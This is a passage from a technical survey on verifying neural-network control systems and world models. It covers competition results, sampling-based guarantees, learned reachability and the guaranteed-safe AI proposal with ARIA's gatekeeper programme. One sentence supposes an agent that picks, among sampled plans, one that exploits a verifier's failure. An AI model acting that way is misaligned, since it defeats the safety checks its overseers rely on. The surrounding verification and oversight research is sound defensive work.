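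Real controllers usually read the state at fixed intervals and hold their output in between. At each reading, the tool propagates the current set of states through the network, then computes a flowpipe up to the next reading. The relaxation error from each pass carries over into the next. Branching on neurons can also multiply the number of sets the tool must track. Two branches per pass would give about 10¹⁵ sets after 50 passes. Tools often split the initial set instead.

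The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural-network control systems (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how the tools track the relation between state and control. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach symbolically joins CROWN's linear bounds to Taylor models from the Flow\* library, so Flow\* still takes part in the competition indirectly.

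### The closed-loop benchmarks of 2026

The category has 12 benchmarks. The table lists the main instances where the goal was a proof, with times in seconds. A dash means the report gives no figure or no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Network passes | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU | 4 | – | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
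| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid | 4 | 60 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | – | 20 | Not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Not proved | – | Not proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 500 | 227, smaller set | Not proved | – |
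| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved |

(CROWN-Reach's failed run appears in its results as "Balancing", which is presumably the cart-pole.)

The quadrotor, with 12 state variables, has the highest state dimension of any benchmark that a tool proved safe. Its position and velocity start anywhere within ±0.4, while its angles and rotation rates start at zero. CROWN-Reach had to split this initial set into 1,024 pieces to prove safety. JuliaReach succeeded only with the range reduced to ±0.004, which makes the set's six-dimensional volume 10¹² times smaller. The airplane benchmark also has 12 variables, but its controller violates the requirement. All three tools showed this within seven seconds, but showing a violation takes only one validated trajectory, so the result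 is little evidence of how well they can prove safety.

Docking remains unsolved although its plant is linear and has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target and so is nonlinear in the state. That can only be part of the reason, because CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably while simulations looked stable. The margin is also very small, since at one corner of the initial set the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved a version with half the range of initial velocities, where the initial speed is at most 0.198.

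The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 control steps. CORA verified the controller for an initial set 40% as wide as the original along each axis, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

How a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times as fast as the other.

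The collision-avoidance benchmark VerticalCAS lets a pilot choose among several accelerations after each advisory. The tools fixed the choice in advance, always taking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest. At the gentlest initial descent rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under both rules. These proofs do not cover a pilot who mixes the choices, because a different acceleration can change later advisories.

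A fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously instead of at intervals. It verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds but found that the single-pendulum controller misses its target. The other three tools proved that the sampled version meets the target, and both results can be correct because the continuous and sampled systems differ. The immrax result for attitude control is unclear because the table lists a violation while the text reports a proof.

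The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* lists five tools, but one of them, NNV, did not return. The other four solved essentially the same problems as before. JuliaReach became faster, for example taking 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum, while the other tools' times stayed about the same.

### A network with 138 million parameters

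*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers far larger networks, but it tests properties of a single pass through a network. The largest is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for VGGNet16. By comparison, the quadrotor controller has about 9,300 parameters and the unsolved docking controller about 68,000.

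Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty here too. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. ACT reported proving all 200, but the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed the instances for which it could find counterexamples, so wrong "proved" answers would probably go undetected. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

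The single-pass results do not transfer to long closed-loop runs for several reasons:

- A classifier property usually concerns small changes to one given image. In a loop, the inputs depend on the earlier outputs, and the set of possible inputs can grow.
- To prove that a classification stays the same, a tool only needs to show that one output exceeds the others. In a loop it needs a tight enclosure of the output values and their relation to the state.
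- The tool can discard its bounds after a single pass. In a loop, their errors become part of the next input.

The competition's "proved" verdicts also lack an independent check. The organisers test counterexamples by running the network, but they can refute a false proof only when a counterexample is known or another tool finds one. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Independent checks matter more as AI systems write the verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code and came within 3% of the winner's score in the main track. It had no incorrect results there, which is encouraging but does not prove it is sound.

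### A single pass that covers all time

An invariant or a Lyapunov function can turn a closed-loop question into a single-pass one, because checking it involves only one step from each state. A tool can therefore combine the controller, the dynamics and the certificate into one network and verify that network.

In the cersyve benchmark, tools check trained certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, covering the whole bounded state space rather than just the neighbourhood of one input. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six certificates and refuting six. The six proofs are not limited to a time horizon, and no error accumulates between steps. However, someone must first train a valid certificate, and the region to cover grows with the dimension.

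Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring-shaped part of the state space. Two tools solved all 80, proving 68 and finding violations in 12. The benchmark models the dynamics with a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor, so the proofs concern that approximation.

### When the controller sees only images

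A tool can check how a perception network responds to small changes in a known image. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP tests whether an object's label stays the same when the camera moves slightly, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot moving at one metre per second covers in 10 microseconds.

A closed-loop proof must account for every image the camera could produce as the system runs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera on an aircraft taxiing on a runway with a generative network. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings, and outputs an image. The generator and controller together form a network with four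 inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so methods for state-based controllers apply.

Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a shadow or a wet patch outside the generator's range. They used a recall metric to compare how well different generators cover the real images, but the metric cannot show that a generator covers all of them.

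A VNN-COMP benchmark based on the same taxiing controller tests whether the joined network, with about 203,000 parameters, stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear model in each region of its inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The linear models can then replace the network in a continuous-time analysis, much as in hybridization. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) developed the approach behind this benchmark in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*.

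Latent variables widen the computed sets. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares a generator that has them with one that produces a single image per state. With the same reachability tool, the generator with latent variables gave flowpipes 2 to 637 times as large. Part of the difference comes from noise in the image background that is irrelevant to control. But the single-image model also leaves out real variation, such as changes in lighting, so its guarantee is narrower.

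*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) brings the variation back in a more controlled form. Each latent variable is a physical quantity with a stated range, so a user can tell which conditions a proof covers. Forward analysis can then prove a starting set safe, and backward analysis can identify starting states that lead to a collision. The model learns from simulated camera images, so the gap between simulated and real images remains unresolved. The "world model" also only renders images and does not predict how actions change the state.

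### When the network is the model

A neural ordinary differential equation has the form x′ = N(x), where N is a network trained on data. On a small region, linear relaxation gives

N(x) = Ax + b + e

where e is an error with known bounds. A tool can treat e as a disturbance and compute a flowpipe step as it would with conservative linearization. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV supports reachability for such equations.

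The resulting proof applies to N. If the true rates never differ from N by more than E, a tool can add E to the disturbance and cover the real system as well. But as with fitted Koopman models, the training data alone cannot establish such a bound. Even a small E can make the computed reachable set too large to be useful over a long horizon, because its effect can grow exponentially, as in the formula given earlier for decomposed flowpipes.

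Latent models use an encoder to compress a high-dimensional observation into a few numbers, then predict how those numbers change. This adds another problem, because several real states may share one latent point. For example, an encoder might keep a car's position but drop its velocity, which can be anything from −10 to 10 metres per second. Even if the velocity stays constant, a sound latent model must allow the car to be anywhere within 10 metres of its starting position after one second, whereas an ordinary trained model predicts a single position.

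*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) addresses this by letting each latent state have a set of possible successors. It also restricts the functions that the encoder can represent and fits the latent dynamics with Gaussian-process regression, which estimates its own uncertainty. The paper claims soundness for the original, unknown system, a claim that has to rest on assumptions about how smooth the system's dynamics are.

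The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) reports a more general condition, under which a barrier function learned in a latent space keeps its guarantee on the real system. The latent dynamics must be approximately conjugate to the true ones. Roughly, if f gives the next real state, F the next latent state and C is the encoder, then

‖C(f(x)) − F(C(x))‖ ≤ ε

for every relevant state x, with ε small enough for the barrier's safety margin. In other words, encoding and then predicting must give almost the same result as waiting and then encoding. Checking this at every x is again a verification problem about the unknown system f.

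*V-MORALS* (2026) uses a three-dimensional latent space to estimate which long-term behaviour each starting state of a cart-pole leads to. The cart-pole has four state variables, and any continuous encoder from a four-dimensional region into three dimensions must map some different states to the same latent point. The estimated regions of starting states therefore need not be exact for the real system. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also uses a learned latent space, in which it plans and checks safety, but it aims for a guarantee that holds with a stated probability instead of one that covers every trajectory.

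## What can sampling guarantee in high dimension?

A tool can obtain a guarantee that tolerates a small probability of failure by running the system many times from random starting states, without enclosing the reachable set. The number of runs can be the same for three variables as for a million.

### Counting safe runs

Suppose that each run draws its starting state and disturbances from a fixed probability distribution, independently of all other runs. Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails. The chance that N runs are all safe is (1 − p)ᴺ, and if p is above some limit ε, this chance is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To make it at most β, we need

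N ≥ ln(1/β)/(−ln(1 − ε)), or roughly ln(1/β)/ε

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, N is 13,809. After 13,809 runs without a failure, we can therefore reject a failure probability above 0.001 at an error level of one in a million. (β is the chance that a system with a higher failure probability would pass this test. It is not the probability that the system at hand is such a system.)

The state dimension doesn't appear in the formula because each run contributes only a yes or a no. A larger system takes longer to simulate but doesn't need more runs. Rarer failures do:

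| Failure probability to reject | Runs, β = 10⁻⁶ | Runs, β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 3,666 |
| 0.001 | 13,809 | 36,823 |
| 0.0001 | 138,149 | 368,396 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 million | 36.8 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 13.8 billion | 36.8 billion |

The number of runs less than triples when β is divided by ten billion, but it grows tenfold when ε is divided by ten. At 1,000 simulations per second, 13.8 billion runs take 160 days.

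The test can also allow some failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs if each run fails with probability ε. If that probability is at most β, they conclude with confidence 1 − β that the true failure rate is at most ε. In a collision-avoidance problem with three cars and nine state variables, they counted 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, a rate of 0.020%. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.026%.

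### Sets that contain the next trajectory

Counting failures tests a set that the user has already chosen. Scenario optimisation computes the set as well. The user picks a family of sets with m adjustable parameters, such as boxes, simulates N trajectories, and finds the smallest set in the family that contains every end state. For convex problems, *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) gives a bound that limits the probability that a new end state falls outside this set to

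ε = (2/N)(ln(1/β) + m)

Conformal prediction instead starts with a predicted trajectory, perhaps from an approximate model, and finds how wide a tube around it has to be:

1. Choose a score that measures how far a trajectory strays from the prediction, such as the largest distance at any time.
2. Compute the score for new trajectories that played no part in building the prediction, say 999 of them.
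3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest.
4. Make the tube wide enough to contain every trajectory with that score or less.

If the next trajectory comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among all the scores, ignoring ties. The trajectory therefore lies inside the tube with 99% probability. This holds for any dynamics, dimension and prediction, but a poor prediction gives a wide tube.

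The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets. About 1 in 20 calibration sets of 999 trajectories gives a tube that more than 1.6% of new trajectories leave. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes how to choose the calibration size so that the stated rate holds with confidence 1 − β for the set actually drawn.

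They also warn that the user must fix the error rate before seeing the calibration results. Lin and Bansal's conformal proof appears to break this rule, because it derives the rate from the number of failures. Their bound still holds, because the same formula follows from the failure count without conformal prediction.

The score must cover the whole trajectory. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that separate bounds for each time step are not enough. With a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, the chance of an error somewhere on the trajectory could be as high as 100%.

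### Where dimension returns

The number of runs required depends on dimension once the user wants to know the shape of the reachable set. In scenario optimisation, this is because m, the number of parameters that describe the set, grows with dimension. With 100 state variables, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula above requires about 428,000 runs for a box (200 parameters), 10.3 million for an ellipsoid (5,150 parameters) and 9.2 billion for a set bounded by a polynomial of degree 4 (about 4.6 million parameters).

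Even a valid bound can miss states far from all the samples. Suppose ten variables start uniformly between 0 and 1, and the system fails only if all ten exceed 0.9. The failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰, so 13,809 runs will almost certainly find nothing. The statistical guarantee is correct, but a worst-case method would report the system as unsafe.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to recover the whole set. They require that every reachable state lie within a distance r of the estimate and every point of the estimate within r of a reachable state. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, L the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and T the time horizon. For sufficiently regular initial sets, the number of samples grows roughly as

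(e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ

They also prove a lower bound for every method based on independent samples, and it grows in the same way. With R = 1, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and a 5% chance of error, the lower bound is about 210 samples in two dimensions, 530,000 in five and 250 billion in ten. These figures are for the worst case, so particular systems may need far fewer samples.

The lower bound doesn't apply if earlier results guide the choice of new samples, so Liu and colleagues tested a guided method on simulated robot arms. The slopes they report imply that halving the error with independent samples takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. Guided sampling reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, but the number of samples still grows faster in higher dimensions.

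### Learned Hamilton-Jacobi solutions

*DeepReach* (2020) represents the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, which is negative where no controller can guarantee safety, with a neural network instead of a grid. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It starts near the end of the time horizon, where V is known, and works backwards.

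A small training error doesn't guarantee an accurate V, so Lin and Bansal check the result roughly as follows:

1. Take all states where the learned V exceeds a margin δ as the candidate safe set.
2. Draw random states from this set and simulate each one with the controller derived from V.
3. Count the failures and calculate ε.
4. If ε is too large, raise δ and check the smaller set.

The check is valid however bad the network is. A poor V only makes the safe set small or empty. Step 4 should use new runs, or a smaller β if it reuses the old ones. Choosing among 1,000 candidate sets with the same runs requires a β 1,000 times smaller, which raises the number of safe runs needed from 13,809 to 20,713.

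An earlier version of the check, from *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, could certify only a set in which no sampled run failed. For the three cars, this set covered 56% of the state space. Allowing some failures raised the coverage to 81% and the limit on the failure probability from 0.001% to 0.026%.

DeepReach alone can fail badly even in low dimensions. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, therefore add approximate values of V to the training data. They obtain each value by simulating many random control sequences and keeping the best. The table shows how much of the state space they could certify with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, except in the last row, which gives the share of the true set:

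| System | State variables | DeepReach | With added values | Hours of training, with added values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a constant gain | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5.0 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3.0 |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 |

For the vertical drone, the true safe set covers 26.2%, so the improved method recovers most of it. The seven-variable car took longer to train than the 40-variable system, and Feng and colleagues conclude that computing time depends mainly on the problem's complexity, not its dimension. However, the 40-variable system is unusually simple because one variable influences the other 39, which don't influence it or each other. Its exact solution can therefore be found by solving two-variable problems. The result shows that a network can learn from samples in 40 dimensions, but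 not that it could do so if all 40 variables interacted.

The newest results come from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*. Their method divides the time horizon into slices and trains one network per slice, working backwards. Each network learns from values computed along simulated steps, which avoids the spatial derivatives of V that make DeepReach hard to train. They also test Steer2Reach, from *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), which picks its training points along simulated trajectories. The table gives the percentage of states labelled safe from which the method's own controller failed, before any statistical correction and with the best learning rate for each method:

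| Method | Vertical drone | Quadrotor, 13 variables | Publisher and subscribers, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.4% | 3.71% | 6.60% |
| DeepReach with added values | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% |

Only one of these twelve rates is below the 0.1% limit that Feng and colleagues used. A user would have to shrink the safe set to meet that limit in the other cases.

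A method can also have a low failure rate and still get the shape of the set badly wrong. Lee and colleagues compared the learned boundary with the true one on 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-dimensional space. DeepReach with added values had the lowest failure rate, but its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 slices and was missing on nine of them. Contract2Reach's boundary had the wrong number of curves on 27 slices and was never missing. The slices occupy so little of the 40-dimensional volume that errors there hardly affect the failure rate.

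Another gap is that Feng and colleagues don't include disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains value functions against an adversarial disturbance, but simulations against one learned adversary cannot rule out a stronger one.

### Outside the sampled distribution

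The failure probability applies only to the distribution that the runs came from. Lee and colleagues draw their test states uniformly, for example, but a real quadrotor doesn't visit all positions, speeds and orientations equally often. If it spends most of its time in a small region where V is wrong, it can fail far more often than in the test.

A bound ε on the failure probability can be extended to cover a limited change in conditions. If the new distribution makes no event more than c times as likely, the failure probability is at most cε. But c can be enormous in high dimensions. If 100 independent variables each have a probability density up to 10% higher than before, c can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With ε = 0.001, the new bound exceeds 1 and is useless, even though the true failure rate may have barely changed.

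Conformal methods have similar corrections. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that weighted conformal prediction works if the user knows how much more or less likely each outcome has become. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version that needs only a limit on the distance between the old and new distributions, but produces larger sets. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers planning among other agents whose behaviour during deployment differs from the calibration data, which also invalidates the ordinary guarantee.

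The runs must also be independent or, for conformal prediction, at least exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists dependence over time and adaptive data collection among the ways this assumption can fail. One drive lasting 13,809 seconds does not provide 13,809 independent runs, because each second starts in the state where the previous one ended.

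An adversary who can choose the starting state breaks the assumption. A failure probability of 0.001 allows one starting state in 1,000 to be unsafe, and the adversary will choose an unsafe one every time. A search can have the same effect without hostile intent. Suppose an agent simulates 1,000 random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. If one plan in 1,000 exploits a failure and such plans score highest, the agent has a 63% chance of picking one.

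### Worst-case methods also assume a model

Worst-case methods depend on assumptions too, since a sound proof covers only the model it was given. Sampling has an advantage here because it can use the real system instead of a model. If 13,809 independent real trials are safe, they bound the failure rate under those conditions, whatever the true equations are. But the learned Hamilton-Jacobi results above all come from simulation, so they depend on both a model and a distribution.

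The worst-case assumption is also easier to defend against an adversary. If a proof assumes that the wind never exceeds 10 metres per second, it holds for any wind pattern within that limit, including the worst. A single reading of 12 metres per second shows that the assumption has failed, whereas one reading rarely shows that a distribution has changed.

Such limits usually have to come from data. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* describes one approach, reachset-conformant identification, which chooses the smallest uncertainty sets for which the model can reproduce every measurement. Later measurements may still fall outside them, but sampling can bound how often this happens. For example, a worst-case proof could show that a vehicle is safe under any disturbances within the limits, even if an adversary chooses them, and independent trials could show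 that disturbances exceed those limits in at most one run in 1,000. The failure probability under the test conditions would then be at most 0.001.

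## How far is this from a world model for open-ended AI?

Every proof described so far starts from a model that someone wrote down or fitted to data, such as the equations of a brake or a beam. Nobody has such a model for an AI system that works in people's homes or acts freely on the internet. Some researchers still hope to prove that such systems are safe, and their proposal describes what the model would have to contain.

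### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system, or each of its outputs, and returns a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

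These correspond to the parts of an ordinary verification problem. The world model replaces the hybrid automaton, the specification replaces the unsafe set, and the verifier does the job of CORA or KeYmaera X. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can prove a proposed plan safe without anyone knowing how the AI found it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, and levels 6 and 7 are certain to cover every case only if they run forever. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. Level 8 provides a formula for how much of the state space remains unchecked after a finite run. Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can include a proof that failure is impossible. Sound flowpipe tools therefore already reach level 9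 on the systems they can handle.

Specifications have a similar scale, from 0 to 7. The ARCH-COMP requirements, such as keeping a beam's velocity below 76, resemble level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.

### What it asks of the world model

The proposal does not ask for a model of everything. It asks for one that covers all future effects relevant to the specification, in enough detail to express that specification, and that over-approximates those effects where feasible. The levels for world models are:

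| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

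A sound abstraction over-approximates the dynamics, so the simplified system can do whatever the real one can do next. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. The heated block obeys a well-understood equation, but the tools do not bound the error from dividing the block into a mesh, so proving a property of the mesh does not yet prove it for the block.

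Human behaviour is harder to model than heat, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, much as a flowpipe tool accounts for every disturbance within given bounds. A single system can also use a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

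### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched a programme to develop these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The programme has £59 million in backing, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It began in mid-2024. Its aims were to show that AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

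Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for changing course. AI progressed faster than expected, so £18 million intended for training specialised models went to tools that AI agents in general can use. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser, as programme director.

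ARIA is now starting with applications in cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. It dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, the area closest to hybrid systems, although existing projects will run to completion. In one of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. Much of the information such a model needs is known only to the people who do the work.

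The change of course is little evidence about whether physical world models are feasible, since ARIA gives other reasons for it. But the modelling problem is also mildest in software. Ammann points to seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She adds that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size, but she expects AI to change this.

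The tooling is meant to provide one mathematical foundation for differential equations, Markov processes, hybrid automata and other models, without requiring a finite number of dimensions. That would make models easier to state and combine, but someone would still have to work out what to put in them. For scientific models of climate, epidemics or economies, Ammann suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which would not rule out wrong predictions.

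### How large the states would be

Genie 3, a model Google DeepMind announced in 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through. It produces 24 colour frames per second, each with 1,280 by 720 pixels, or 2,764,800 numbers. One frame isn't a complete state, because it doesn't show speeds or anything out of view. A model that used the last minute of frames to fill in what is missing would take in about 4 billion numbers.

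Other learned world models compress what they observe. DreamerV2, which learned to play Atari games by training on its own predictions, represents each moment with 32 variables of 32 possible values each, plus 600 continuous numbers. DreamerV3 uses up to several thousand numbers. Tools for linear systems can handle states of that size, but these models predict the next state with a neural network, and the closed-loop benchmarks with neural networks have at most 12 state variables.

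Weather models are much larger. GraphCast, a learned model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, covers the globe with a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. At each point it predicts five quantities at the surface and six more at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million in total.

There is no standard figure for how many state variables a household robot's world model needs, but we can make a rough count that leaves out people. A wheeled base and two arms with seven joints each have 17 coordinates and 17 speeds in total, or 34 state variables. Each loose rigid object adds 12, the same number as a drone, so 100 objects bring the total to about 1,200. A cloth modelled as 2,500 moving points would add another 15,000.

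State dimension is the wrong measure for a software agent. A computer's memory has no continuous variables, so its state dimension is zero by the definition used here, but 8 GB of memory contains 64 billion bits, each of which can matter.

### The gap on each axis

The table compares these systems with the ARCH-COMP results of 2026. The entries for the three open-ended systems are rough estimates.

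| Axis | Verified benchmarks | Household robot | Software agent | Global weather model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 125,000 if linear, 15 if nonlinear | About 1,200, without cloth or people | No continuous variables, 64 billion bits | About 236 million |
| Nonlinearity | Products, trigonometric terms, small neural networks | Friction, impacts, soft objects | Arbitrary program logic | Air flow, condensation, chaos |
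| Horizon | 300 minutes for a spacecraft, 500 control steps for a cart-pole, unlimited with an invariant | Months, with millions of control steps a day | Hours to weeks, with billions of instructions a second | About ten days for a forecast, decades for climate |
| Switching | 1,001 jumps at known times, or a few at uncertain times | 4,950 pairs of objects that may touch | A possible branch every few instructions | Thresholds for cloud, rain and ice in every cell |
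| Number of agents | Three vehicles with known controllers | Residents, visitors, pets | Users, attackers, other AI systems | None, unless people's responses matter |
| Knowledge of the equations | Complete by assumption | Good for the robot, poor for people | Exact for local code, often missing for remote services | Good for air flow, approximate for clouds |

The entries in the verified column come from different systems. The heated block with 125,000 variables has no switching, the brake with 1,001 jumps has four variables and a clock, and the vehicles with uncertain radio contact have linear dynamics. No benchmark combines even two of these extremes, so a system that needs all of them is further from what has been verified than any single row shows.

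The first row is also the easiest to misread, because the number of variables alone doesn't determine how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the heated block because it has one uncertain starting temperature, one output and a sparse linear equation. JuliaReach could not verify a spacecraft model with only four variables when the spacecraft could abort at any time in a five-minute window, even though the heated block has about 31,000 times as many variables. A weather model has 1,900 times as many variables as the block, but it is harder mainly because its equations are nonlinear and chaotic and its starting state is uncertain almost everywhere.

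### What more computing power could close

A zonotope for the household robot's 1,200 variables, with ten generators per variable, would take about 115 MB, so memory would not prevent the analysis. For the weather model, a zonotope with one generator per variable would take about 440 petabytes at every time step. A box would take only 3.8 GB, but the wrapping effect would soon make it useless. Larger computers and methods that exploit sparse structure could narrow the gap between the memory needed and the memory available.

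They would help less with nonlinearity and switching. If the 1,200 variables had wide ranges, splitting each range in half would produce about 10³⁶¹ pieces. Assume-guarantee reasoning might help where objects don't interact. For example, it could treat two cups on different shelves separately until the robot carries one to the other. How well this would work in a cluttered home is unknown, because none of the benchmarks resembles one.

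Chaos limits how far ahead weather can be predicted, even with unlimited computing power. Forecasts of particular weather lose most of their skill after about two weeks, and a sound reachable set would soon be too wide to use. An invariant might still bound the temperature for all time, but a grid operator could not use it to predict how much wind to expect in three weeks. Weather services instead run several dozen forecasts from slightly different starting states. If these were independent samples from the right distribution and none of 50 runs produced a storm, we could reject only storm probabilities above about 6% at the 5% significance level.

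The last two rows differ because they concern information that nobody has supplied. A verifier can analyse every line of a local program and prove that it sends requests only to approved servers, but it can't tell whether a request will trigger a fault on a server without that server's code. Access to the code would help, but a faster computer would not. There is no equivalent code for the people who read the agent's messages.

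### The case for narrow guarantees

Supporters of the proposal answer that a safety proof rarely needs all of this information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, points out that the world model can be an over-approximation, which has to be accurate but not exact. The proof then doesn't need complete knowledge of the starting state either.

Coarse abstractions can work surprisingly well. The reply cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but modeling it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The spring model had no certified error bound, so this success doesn't yet show that coarse abstractions can support proofs. The reply suggests monitoring the real system for deviations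 from the model and switching to a backup controller when they appear.

A backup controller can also shorten the time horizon that has to be verified. Before an advanced controller acts, the verifier checks only that a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. This check covers a couple of time steps and the recovery, even if the system runs for months. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise propose approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

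The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over a million steps requires an ε of about 10⁻⁸. Establishing such a rate from data takes about 1.4 billion independent tests without an error, by the formula for counting safe runs, and those tests must resemble the situations the AI will create. The formula is sound, but long tasks require a very accurate model.

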